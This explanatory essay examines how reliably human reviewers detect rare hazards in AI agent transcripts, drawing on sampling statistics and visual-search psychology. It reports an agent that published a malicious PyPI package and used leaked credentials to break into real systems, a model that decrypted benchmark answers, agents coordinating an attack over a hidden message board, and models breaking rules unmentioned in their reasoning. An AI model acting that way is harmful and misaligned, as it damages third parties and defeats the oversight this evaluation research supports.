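# How reliably people find rare hazards by exploring AI agent behaviour

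## What exploratory review is and what it must get right

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps. Software carries out each action the model chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the result so that the model can choose the next action, until the task ends. A transcript is the record of one run. It contains the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and, where available, the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. Evaluators produce thousands of transcripts and read some of them to look for hazards, meaning behaviour that could cause severe harm, whether or not it did so in that run. Much of this reading is exploratory: the reader decides what to look at next and has no fixed list of things to find. Developers and evaluators treat an unsuccessful search as evidence that a system is safe, so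 it matters how reliably these readers find a hazard that occurs in only a handful of transcripts among thousands.

A run from 2026 shows what a transcript can contain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, a test of hacking skill in which the agent must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a secret string of text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the agent found a document telling a fictional firm's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name. Registering required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number.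 The agent tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter a security company's infrastructure.

The exercise's score records only whether the agent submits the flag. This run ended when the session timed out, so a table of results would presumably have shown one more failed attempt. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general point with two coding agents that get the same score, although one fails through a syntax error and the other by deleting an entire branch of the code.

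Scores can mislead about ability too. The Decoder reported that on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the encryption method and password in public code, and decrypted all 1,266 answers. Scores can also understate ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents built on nine models 71 hacking tasks and collected 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. AISI's summary of the case study, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, reports that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and a pass rate doesn't distinguish these refusals from inability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a flawed test in which one agent's instructions contained examples from the benchmark it was taking. The evaluators learned this from the logs only after they had finished testing.

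Better-built tests would remove some of these problems, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The PyPI run supports their point, because its designers had not planned for an open connection.

### How people explore transcripts

In exploratory review, the reviewer decides where to look in records that already exist. In a random-sample audit, the auditor picks transcripts at random and can therefore estimate how common a behaviour is, with a margin of error. In a checklist review, the reader looks for the items on a fixed list. Live monitoring, usually done by a program, takes place while the agent is running and can stop an action before it takes effect.

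Projects often combine exploratory review with labelling against a fixed list. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts first read agents' research runs without a list, grouping and regrouping the failures they saw until further reading turned up no new kind. Three experts then labelled each sampled run against the resulting list. Reading until nothing new turns up works well for common failures. But a kind of failure that occurs once in ten thousand runs will seldom appear even in a long stretch of reading, so readers can stop without having seen it.

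The most detailed advice on exploring comes from *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), a guide by AISI staff and co-authors at other institutes and universities. Exploration is the third step, after stating the purpose of the analysis and organising the records, and before building any scanner (a program, from keyword search to a language model, that checks transcripts for a specified pattern). Because nobody can read everything in a large collection, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues advise reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, sampling across different lengths and scores, and oversampling rare but critical categories. For agents, they also suggest looking at runs that hit a limit or a tool error, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Whoever reads the transcripts keeps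 notes of patterns and where they occurred.

Their worked example starts with unexpectedly low scores on hacking tasks. The analysts read low-scoring runs and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few cases but missed refusals worded differently. They then built a language-model scanner with a written definition of refusal.

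Most of this advice is to look where there are visible signs of trouble, such as an error, an odd score or an unusual length. The PyPI run timed out, which might well have led a reader to it. No such sign would lead a reader to a hazard in a run of ordinary length with an ordinary score.

The guide also states that "exploration alone is not sufficient to establish rigorous evidence". For that, Dubois and colleagues ask for systematic statistical analysis across transcripts, messages or conditions, and they warn against drawing conclusions from chosen examples. In their own case, analysts who picked runs because the scores looked wrong could establish that refusals occurred but not how often, and they had learned little about the runs they had not opened. One transcript is enough to prove that a behaviour exists, which is why Kirgis and colleagues think a small number of identified incidents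 may be all that a safety analysis needs. Proving that a behaviour is absent takes far more evidence, and the guide offers exploration only as a way to form hypotheses, not to rule out hazards.

### Counting hits and misses

The same paper by Kirgis and colleagues provides a small set of real counts that we can use to define the measures of error. They checked by hand the 50 tasks in a customer-service test for agents, looking for faults such as a wrong answer key, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 do the same check from transcripts. The arithmetic is the same for faulty tasks as it is for hazards.

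| | Sonnet 4.5 flagged it | Sonnet 4.5 passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty task | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Sound task | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that have the fault (here 25 of 50, or 50%). Recall is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags (24 of 25, or 96%). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags (9 of 25, or 36%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty (24 of 33, or 73%).

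Precision falls steeply when the target is rare. Suppose a reviewer with the same recall and false-alarm rate reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain a hazard. The reviewer flags nine or ten of the hazards and about 3,600 harmless transcripts, so fewer than 3 flags in 1,000 are right. Human reviewers would have lower recall, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a reviewer who flags nothing is right 99.9% of the time but has a recall of zero. For rare and severe events, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to focus on avoiding misses, because a person can check a short list of flags by hand.

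Recall is the hardest of these to measure, because it requires a count of what the reviewer missed. Dubois and colleagues tell analysts to sample the transcripts that a scanner did not flag. Anthropic corrected a BrowseComp score for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection program flagged three illegitimate solutions that the original had missed. The reference count may also be disputable. Amazon AGI's separate manual check of the customer-service test agreed with Kirgis and colleagues' check on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

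Prevalence depends on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic's first review of its hacking exercises covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, about one in 23,500. After a seventh run came to light, the company searched some 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as severe. That lowered the rate to about one in 69 million, although the agents had not become any safer.

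### The argument from finding nothing

When capable reviewers explore material and find nothing catastrophic, people often conclude that there is probably nothing catastrophic to find. Current versions of this inference are usually hedged and seldom rest on human reading alone. In August, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that after an initial scan it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. When Anthropic discovered that contractors had been chatting with its models without the usual bioweapon filters, a model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff read the 62 that internal work and deliberate testing did not explain, plus 30 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Redwood Research, a group that works on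 AI safety, points out that Anthropic's risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview depends on the premise that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment if the model had it.

The inference is sound to the extent that this premise holds. Let *p* be the probability, before the review, that a hazard exists, and *r* the probability that the review would report an existing hazard. If the reviewers report nothing, the probability that a hazard exists becomes *p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *pr*). If *p* is 20%, a review that reports nothing lowers the probability to about 2% when *r* = 0.9, but only to about 15% when *r* = 0.3 and just over 19% when *r* = 0.05.

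For a person exploring transcripts, *r* depends on four things happening in turn:

1. The hazard appears in the material.
2. Someone opens the item that contains it.
3. That person notices it.
4. That person recognises its importance and pursues it.

*r* is the product of the four steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If each probability is 90%, *r* is 66%. If readers open only 5% of the relevant items and the other steps stay at 90%, *r* drops to under 4%. Perfecting those other steps would raise it only to 5%, because the product can never exceed its smallest factor. The skill of "capable" reviewers mainly affects noticing and pursuing, and to some degree choosing what to open, but it can't help with behaviour that the tests never brought out. A claim about how the agent will behave in future therefore needs the first premise, though a claim that these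 particular transcripts are clean does not.

Anthropic's incidents show problems at every step. On the first step, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. When the company later built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the rate in ordinary use is surely lower. Still, earlier reviewers could not have read about this behaviour, because their tests gave the model no occasion for it.

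The second step failed for months. The first three incidents found dated back as far as April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in, and had identified all three by the next day. A fourth incident, from January, was found only in August because the automated search had missed a set of transcripts. The later scan of 481 million transcripts found all four again, but this is a limited check on its recall because all four came from exercises built by the same outside partner.

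The evidence on noticing hazards comes from an automated monitor rather than human reviewers. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. When the model's written reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. In that reasoning, the model repeatedly insisted that the environment was a simulation. Human readers may be harder to persuade, but they would have the same text in front of them. They also can't rely on the reasoning to reveal a hazard. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often broke the rules of a task without mentioning it in their reasoning.

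The fourth step requires judgement. In July, Anthropic's staff had the transcripts and had seen the attacks, but they described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September they had changed their minds. They had shown each tool result from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised in its reasoning that the systems were real for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets having relied on what the model said it believed. The first interpretation did limited damage because the company kept investigating, but a reviewer who classifies a less conspicuous case as a configuration fault may never return to it.

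All of this assumes that one transcript is enough to reveal the hazard, as it was with the PyPI run. Dubois and colleagues distinguish patterns in a single message, in a whole transcript and across a population of transcripts, and some hazards exist only at the last level. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents in the break-in that OpenAI disclosed used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader who opens one side of such an exchange may see only a harmless note. If the evidence is split between two transcripts and the reader opens a random tenth of the collection, the chance of opening both is about one in a hundred, and the reader must still connect them.

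## How much a limited sample of transcripts can show

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts, 5 of which contain a hazard, and a reviewer has time to read 200. The reviewer picks the 200 at random and recognises the hazard in 70% of the hazardous transcripts they open. Even at that rate, which is probably generous for targets this rare, the reviewer will most likely find no hazards.

### The chance of finding a hazard

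Let *p* be the prevalence of hazards (here 0.05%) and *n* the number of transcripts the reviewer opens at random. Each transcript is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of opening at least one hazard is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 10% for 200 transcripts. The reviewer must also notice the hazard, so if *r* is the reviewer's recall on opened transcripts, the chance of reporting at least one is 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ, or about 7%. About 93 in 100 such reviews would report nothing, although the collection contains five hazards.

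The reviewer would have to read about 6,400 of the 10,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of reporting at least one of the five. Some real hazards are rarer still. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its first review of hacking exercises occurred about once in 23,500 runs, so a random sample of 200 would have had less than a 1% chance of including one.

Small samples work much better for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. A sample of 200 runs will almost certainly include a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that shop on web pages, drew 200 episodes at random. One researcher annotated every episode and a second checked the annotations. The study used the annotations only to identify recurring behaviours, which it then tested in controlled experiments. That is a sensible use of 200 episodes, since a sample of that size would usually miss a behaviour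 that occurs once in 2,000 runs.

### What a clean sample rules out

A review that reports nothing still rules out high prevalences. The usual convention is to reject any prevalence that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. With perfect recall, the upper bound *p* after *n* clean transcripts satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean transcripts, the upper bound is about 1.5%.

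Imperfect recall raises the upper bound to about 3/(*nr*), because the reviewer reports hazards at the rate *pr* instead of *p*. In the example, that gives 3/(200 × 0.7), or about 2.1%. That would mean about 214 hazardous transcripts in the collection, more than forty times the true number. The 95% means that if the prevalence were above 2.1%, fewer than one review in twenty would report no hazards. It doesn't mean that the prevalence is 95% likely to be below 2.1%.

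To bound the prevalence at 0.01%, the evaluator would need about 43,000 clean transcripts, over four times as many as they have. Reading them at ten minutes each would take roughly 7,100 hours, or four years of full-time work, and many agent transcripts take far longer. The bound also applies only to the kind of runs sampled, so the prevalence may differ if users later give the agent different tasks.

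### Reading where trouble seems likely

Purposive sampling means picking transcripts for a reason, such as an error or a suspiciously quick success. Dubois and colleagues also suggest runs that barely passed or failed and tasks whose scores varied a lot between attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds apparent successes in which the agent skipped verification or needed an unexplained retry, but says the evidence for its procedure is limited.

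Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts show such a sign, and that 4 of the 5 hazards are among them. A reviewer who reads 200 of these 1,000 has about a 45% chance of reporting a hazard, compared with 7% for random reading. The signs appear in 80% of the hazardous transcripts but only 10% of all transcripts, so each transcript the reviewer opens is eight times as likely to contain a hazard as one picked at random. Selecting transcripts this way helps only if the signs are more common in hazardous transcripts than in others, and it is worse than random reading if they are less common.

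Experiments show that choosing which actions to review can reveal cheating sooner or later than reviewing them in random order. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) ranked agents' actions for review, starting with those that were unusually common in one group of runs, such as one model's, compared with other groups. They tested the ranking on three collections that contained known cheating, using fixed rules to decide which actions counted as cheating. On average, the first cheating action came 1st, 4th and 3rd in their ranking, compared with 6th, 91st and 29th in random order. But when they instead picked actions to be as unlike each other as possible, the first cheating action came later than in random order, for example 149th instead of 91st. The cheating in that collection made up 1.1% of actions and formed dense clusters, which a search for variety tends to miss. These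 results may not apply to hazards as rare as 0.05%, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

A useful signal for choosing what to check can still miss most of the errors. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents extract clinical trial results into a table, and people check the cells on which the agents disagree. These cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. Checking them was much better than checking the same number at random, but the other 60% of the errors were in cells on which the agents agreed, so people had no reason to check them.

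This is why the bound does not apply to a purposive search. A reviewer who reads only from the 1,000 transcripts with signs has no chance of opening the other 9,000, so even if the reviewer finds no hazards, those 9,000 could contain any number of them. The bound also does not apply when a reviewer follows hunches, because nobody can say how likely they were to open any particular transcript.

Evaluators can keep a valid bound if they record how likely each task or run was to be selected. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows that testers may favour some tasks, and change which ones they favour during testing, as long as they know how far their sampling departs from the population they care about and no part of that population becomes too unlikely to be picked. They then weight each failure to correct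 for how much its task was oversampled. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a test of the software that runs agents, uses a design of this kind. For each combination of model and software, its main sample contains 60 runs that fell short of full marks and 20 that received full marks, and the records include each run's probability of selection.

A simpler compromise is to spend half the reading time on transcripts with signs and half on a random sample of all transcripts. The table compares the three designs for 200 transcripts and 70% recall. "Signs work" means 4 of the 5 hazards show a sign, and "signs fail" means none do.

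| Choice of transcripts | Chance of reporting a hazard if signs work | Chance if signs fail | Upper bound on prevalence after a clean review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 7% | 7% | 2.1% |
| All with signs | 45% | 0% | None |
| Half and half | 28% | 3% | 4.3% |

Reviewers who mainly want to find a hazard should focus mostly on transcripts that show signs of one, but they need the randomly selected half of the sample if they have to report how common hazards might be.

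### Why "nothing new" does not mean nothing is left

Reviewers who explore transcripts also want to know whether they have seen every kind of failure. Many stop reading when they find nothing new, a point qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. The experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* did this, and the annotators for *AgentRx* (2026) read until further runs "no longer introduced new failure phenomena".

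If a reader reads 50 transcripts in a row without finding anything new, by the rule of three up to 6% of transcripts could still be of kinds the reader has not seen. In a collection of 10,000, that is up to 600 transcripts.

The Good-Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next transcript will show a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the number of transcripts read. If 6 kinds of failure appear once each in 200 transcripts, the estimated chance is 6/200, or 3%.

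Suppose kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of transcripts. A sample of *n* transcripts will not include it with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, so the average share of transcripts belonging to unseen kinds is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all kinds. The average number of kinds that appear exactly once is the sum of *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by *n* gives almost the same quantity, so a reader can estimate the share belonging to unseen kinds by counting the kinds that appear exactly once and dividing by *n*.

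Ecologists use this method to estimate how many species remain undiscovered. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of semi-random inputs to try to crash it. Each distinct path through the software's code counts as a species. In one test of an image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours without a crash. It had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. Any undiscovered crash would lie on an undiscovered path, so the chance that the next input would cause a crash was no higher than that.

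The test also shows that the time since the last discovery can be a very misleading guide to how soon the next will come. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found no new path for 18 minutes, but the Good-Turing estimate implied a new path about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, it had found a new path only 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated wait for the next had risen to 15 minutes. Böhme found that the time since the last discovery could fluctuate by up to four orders of magnitude.

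Two differences make the method weaker for transcripts. The first is that exploring readers follow leads, so their samples are not random. Fuzzers also build on earlier successes, and Böhme's estimates for them were still mostly accurate, with one large error. Ten minutes into the test, the forecast was that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, but it reached 83.3%. A reader who follows a promising lead could find a whole group of new failures just as suddenly.

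The other difference is scale. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the Good-Turing estimate is off by no more than 1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*N*) for *N* random samples. At 95% confidence, this allows an error of up to 36 percentage points for 200 transcripts and 5 points for 10,000. Typical errors are smaller than these worst-case limits, but the five hazards in the running example account for only 0.05% of transcripts, far less than either margin.

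Li and colleagues developed a tighter bound that remains valid even if testers check it after every run and stop as soon as it looks good enough. They tested it on real coding-agent sessions, whose failures a language model had sorted into 538 categories. Even with perfect labels, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the next one had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. When they used cheap, error-prone labels and checked only some of them, they needed 896 checked labels but had to sample 8,943 sessions.

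The most direct evidence on saturation comes from Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They sorted 3,211 failed debates between AI agents into 26 detailed kinds of failure, then measured how many kinds would turn up in smaller random samples. Fifty debates were enough to recover every broad category, and someone reading them could easily have concluded that the list was complete. The detailed kinds took much longer:

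| Debates sampled | Detailed kinds found, on average |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Sycophancy, where an agent defers to others instead of judging for itself, was one of the kinds that took longest to appear. It occurred in only one debate, so a random sample of 200 would include it about 6% of the time. These percentages are based on a list of kinds built from the same 3,211 debates, so they can't account for kinds that none of the debates contained.

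Building a list of failure categories can even remove rare cases that someone has already found. Pitre and colleagues told the language model that merged their categories not to keep "tiny one-off labels". This gives a tidier description of common failures, but a reviewer looking for catastrophes should keep a separate list of the one-offs.

### Planting hazards to measure recall

All of these calculations need a value for recall, which evaluators can't get from ordinary reading. They can estimate it by planting known hazards, called seeded cases, among the transcripts without telling the reviewer which they are. If they plant 20 and the reviewer reports 14, the estimated recall is 70%. With so few cases, the true value could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, which would put the bound from 200 clean transcripts between 1.8% and 3.1%.

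One working model is threat image projection, used in airport security. It inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, records whether the officer spots them, and gives immediate feedback. Many countries require it. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

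That 88% is probably higher than the hit rate for real threats. When 51 officers rated 600 of the airport's test images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, and some lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The officers judged 65% of images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect unrealistic threats to be easier to spot. They still consider the scores useful for comparing officers, because those who do well on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

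Realistic cases may be even harder to produce for transcripts. If an evaluator edits a harmful command into a harmless run, the later tool results and messages won't reflect what the command did unless they are edited too, and a reviewer may notice the inconsistency before the hazard. Instructing an agent to misbehave produces a consistent record, but the misbehaviour may be more blatant than anything the agent would do unprompted. Either way, evaluators can plant only the kinds of hazard they have thought of. Planting hazards also makes them more common, and people catch more targets when targets are common. Planting 20 cases among 200 transcripts, for example, raises the prevalence to at least 10%. If the reviewer in the example catches only 35% of real hazards, half the rate for planted ones, the true bound is 4.3% instead of 2.1%.

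If evaluators plant cases only among transcripts that a reviewer is certain to read, the cases measure only noticing and reporting. If evaluators scatter them through all 10,000 transcripts, they also measure whether the reviewer opens the right ones. A reviewer who reads 200 transcripts at random would report only 1.4% of the scattered cases. Scattering is especially useful for a purposive search, because evaluators otherwise can't measure how much the search misses. The scattered cases must have the same lengths, scores and errors that real hazards would have, or the search will look better or worse than it is.

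### What to believe after finding nothing

A review that reports nothing should make everyone somewhat less worried, and the earlier formula, an application of Bayes' rule, gives the amount. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% probability that the collection contains five hazards and an 80% probability that it contains none. After a clean random review, which had a 7% chance of reporting one of the five, the probability of hazards falls only to 19%. A clean purposive search with a 45% chance of success would instead lower it to 12%, even though it provides no bound on prevalence. The larger drop is justified only if the signs mark most hazards. Someone who thinks the signs are equally likely to mark most hazards or none should put the search's chance of success at about 23%, and would end up at 16%.

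People usually consider more than two possibilities. Suppose they give an 80% probability to no hazards, 10% to five and 10% to 500. If the collection has 500 hazards, the chance that 200 random transcripts contain none is less than one in a thousand. If it has five, the sample will probably contain none. A clean review therefore raises the probability of no hazards to about 90% and the probability of five slightly, from 10% to 10.4%. The total probability of any hazard falls from 20% to 10.4%, but only because the review has nearly eliminated the possibility of 500.

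Even a small remaining probability of a catastrophic failure can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. Reading more transcripts does help with failures that are rare but detectable. If a reviewer read about 1,850 random transcripts and reported nothing, the odds that the collection contained five hazards rather than none would halve. If the reviewer read all 10,000 and reported nothing, the only remaining doubt would be whether they had failed to recognise a hazard. A reviewer with 70% recall would miss a single hazard three times in ten, so an initial 20% probability that the collection contained one would fall only to 7%.

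## Why people overlook rare targets that are in plain view

A reviewer who has opened the right transcript can still miss the hazard. The examples in the previous section assumed that this happens three times in ten. Psychologists have measured, mostly with pictures, how often people miss a target in plain view, and the rate depends heavily on how rare the target is.

### The prevalence effect

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage, and told them after each answer whether they were right. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), who report these figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, dispute the explanation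 for the effect.

Rarity also makes people more likely to miss loosely defined targets in moving scenes. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed 16 drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a braking car or an animal on the road. The drivers missed 18.2% of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when 4% did. Another 32 drivers missed 36.6% at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. Each of these 32 drivers saw only five hazards in the 1% condition, so the 56.9% figure is rough.

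People are probably even more likely to miss targets that are rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from *Airport Scanner*, an app in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. Players missed the rarest items most often, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Expertise does little to prevent these misses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Search Gets Real* describes how Wolfe and his colleagues slipped test cases into the everyday work of radiologists looking for cancer. The radiologists also missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe that found a miss rate as high as 30% among radiologists. In breast screening, only three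 or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. However, a large 2003 radiology study by Gur and colleagues, cited by Fleck and Mitroff, found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

### Stricter judgement and earlier quitting

One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target. Signal detection theory separates this reluctance from any change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items. If *H* is a person's recall, *F* is their false-alarm rate, and *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, then sensitivity is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). The criterion, which measures reluctance to say "present", is −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2.

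In the first road experiment, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% as hazards became rarer. The drivers' sensitivity, or ability to tell hazards from ordinary traffic, did not change significantly. Their criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, meaning they needed more evidence before they reported a hazard.

When hazards are rare, requiring stronger evidence before reporting one reduces total errors. At the drivers' error rates, 500 clips containing 20 hazards would produce about 8 misses and 7 false alarms. If the drivers had kept the criterion they used when half the clips contained hazards, they would have made about 4 misses and 41 false alarms. The stricter criterion is therefore reasonable if misses and false alarms are equally bad.

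In signal detection theory, the ideal reviewer flags an item when the evidence is at least *K* times as likely to come from a hazard as from a harmless item. If *p* is the prevalence, *K* is (1 − *p*)/*p* multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. With 5 hazards in 10,000 transcripts, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1,999, so a reviewer who considers the two errors equally bad should flag almost nothing. For someone looking for catastrophes, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is 2,000 times as bad, *K* is about 1, and the reviewer should flag anything that looks even slightly more like a hazard than like harmless behaviour.

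*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, low prevalence made the criterion stricter by 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The average shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Few studies used prevalences below 1%, though severe hazards in transcripts are likely to be that rare. The stable sensitivity may also explain the 2003 radiology study, because a measure of accuracy that combines misses and false alarms can stay level while misses rise.

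The second explanation is that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. They answer "absent" faster, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer objects. Eye tracking can separate early stopping from strict judgement. A miss is a search error if the person's eyes never landed on the target, and an identification error if they landed on it and the person still answered "absent".

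People often miss targets they never looked at, as well as targets they did look at. In one experiment in Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), 32 students looked for a T or an O among 24 letters, and each target appeared in 10% of displays. They missed 32% of the targets. In 17.8% of the displays with a target, they never looked at it. These search errors made up just over half of the misses. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites estimates that more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss lie in areas they never looked at.

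A reader who stops too early needs to read more of the transcript, but one who reads the crucial line and dismisses it needs a lower threshold for flagging.

### Are the misses just hasty keypresses?

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many people saw the rare target, but only after they had pressed "absent" out of habit. They had 20 people search for tools among toys, clothes, birds and other objects, and let 10 of these people press a key to reverse their previous answer.

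| Targets present in | Missed without a correction key | Missed with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of displays | 10% | 4% |
| 10% of displays | 19% | 10% |
| 2% of displays | 31% | 10% |

The second group initially missed 27% of the rarest targets, then used the key to correct most of those misses. People without the key slowed down after a miss even though nobody told them about it, which suggests that they often knew they had missed a target.

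Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, which used more realistic images of baggage. The road experiments support their finding. Drivers who could change each answer before moving on still missed 34.1% of hazards at 4% prevalence, compared with 18.0% at 50%. Haste seems to explain much of the effect when targets are easy to recognise and people answer every few seconds, but little of it when the judgement is hard.

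Transcript reviewers rarely work at that speed, and they can go back to earlier transcripts. They should therefore avoid most of the errors that Fleck and Mitroff identified, but they have to suspect that a transcript contained a hazard before they go back to it.

### Unexpected targets, second targets and long watches

Three other failures resemble the prevalence effect but have different causes.

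In inattentional blindness, people fail to notice something obvious that they were not looking for. Simons and Chabris asked people to count the passes in a ball game, and about half failed to report a person in a gorilla suit who walked through it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe later inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans. Radiologists searching for small, white, round nodules missed the large black gorilla, although their eyes almost always landed on or near it. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, argue that the radiologists' expertise drew their attention towards nodule-like spots and away from the gorilla. Experts can look at something without taking it in, so a log of the transcript pages a reviewer displayed would overstate what they examined.

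Hazards in exploratory review fall between a completely unexpected object and a well-defined target, because reviewers want to catch anything dangerous but can't list every form it might take. To study this kind of search, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, asked people to look for both specific objects, such as one particular shoe, and anything in a broad category, such as animals or fruit. Even these categories are much narrower than "behaviour that could cause severe harm". When the category targets were much rarer than the specific ones, people missed them at seven times the rate of the specific ones. Recognising a lemon as a fruit takes longer than recognising a memorised shoe, and people used to quick recognition move on too soon.

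People easily miss a second target after finding a first. Radiologists have known since the 1960s that they tend to overlook a second abnormality on an X-ray, a failure they call satisfaction of search. A team at Duke University tested the idea for luggage after the United States banned liquids from flights in 2006, which gave screeners many easy targets, as Innovations Report's *Contraband could hide in plain sight* describes. However, *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* used the standard set-up and found no drop in accuracy for the second target. In transcripts, a reviewer could note a trivial fault, such as a syntax error, and close a run that also contains a hazard.

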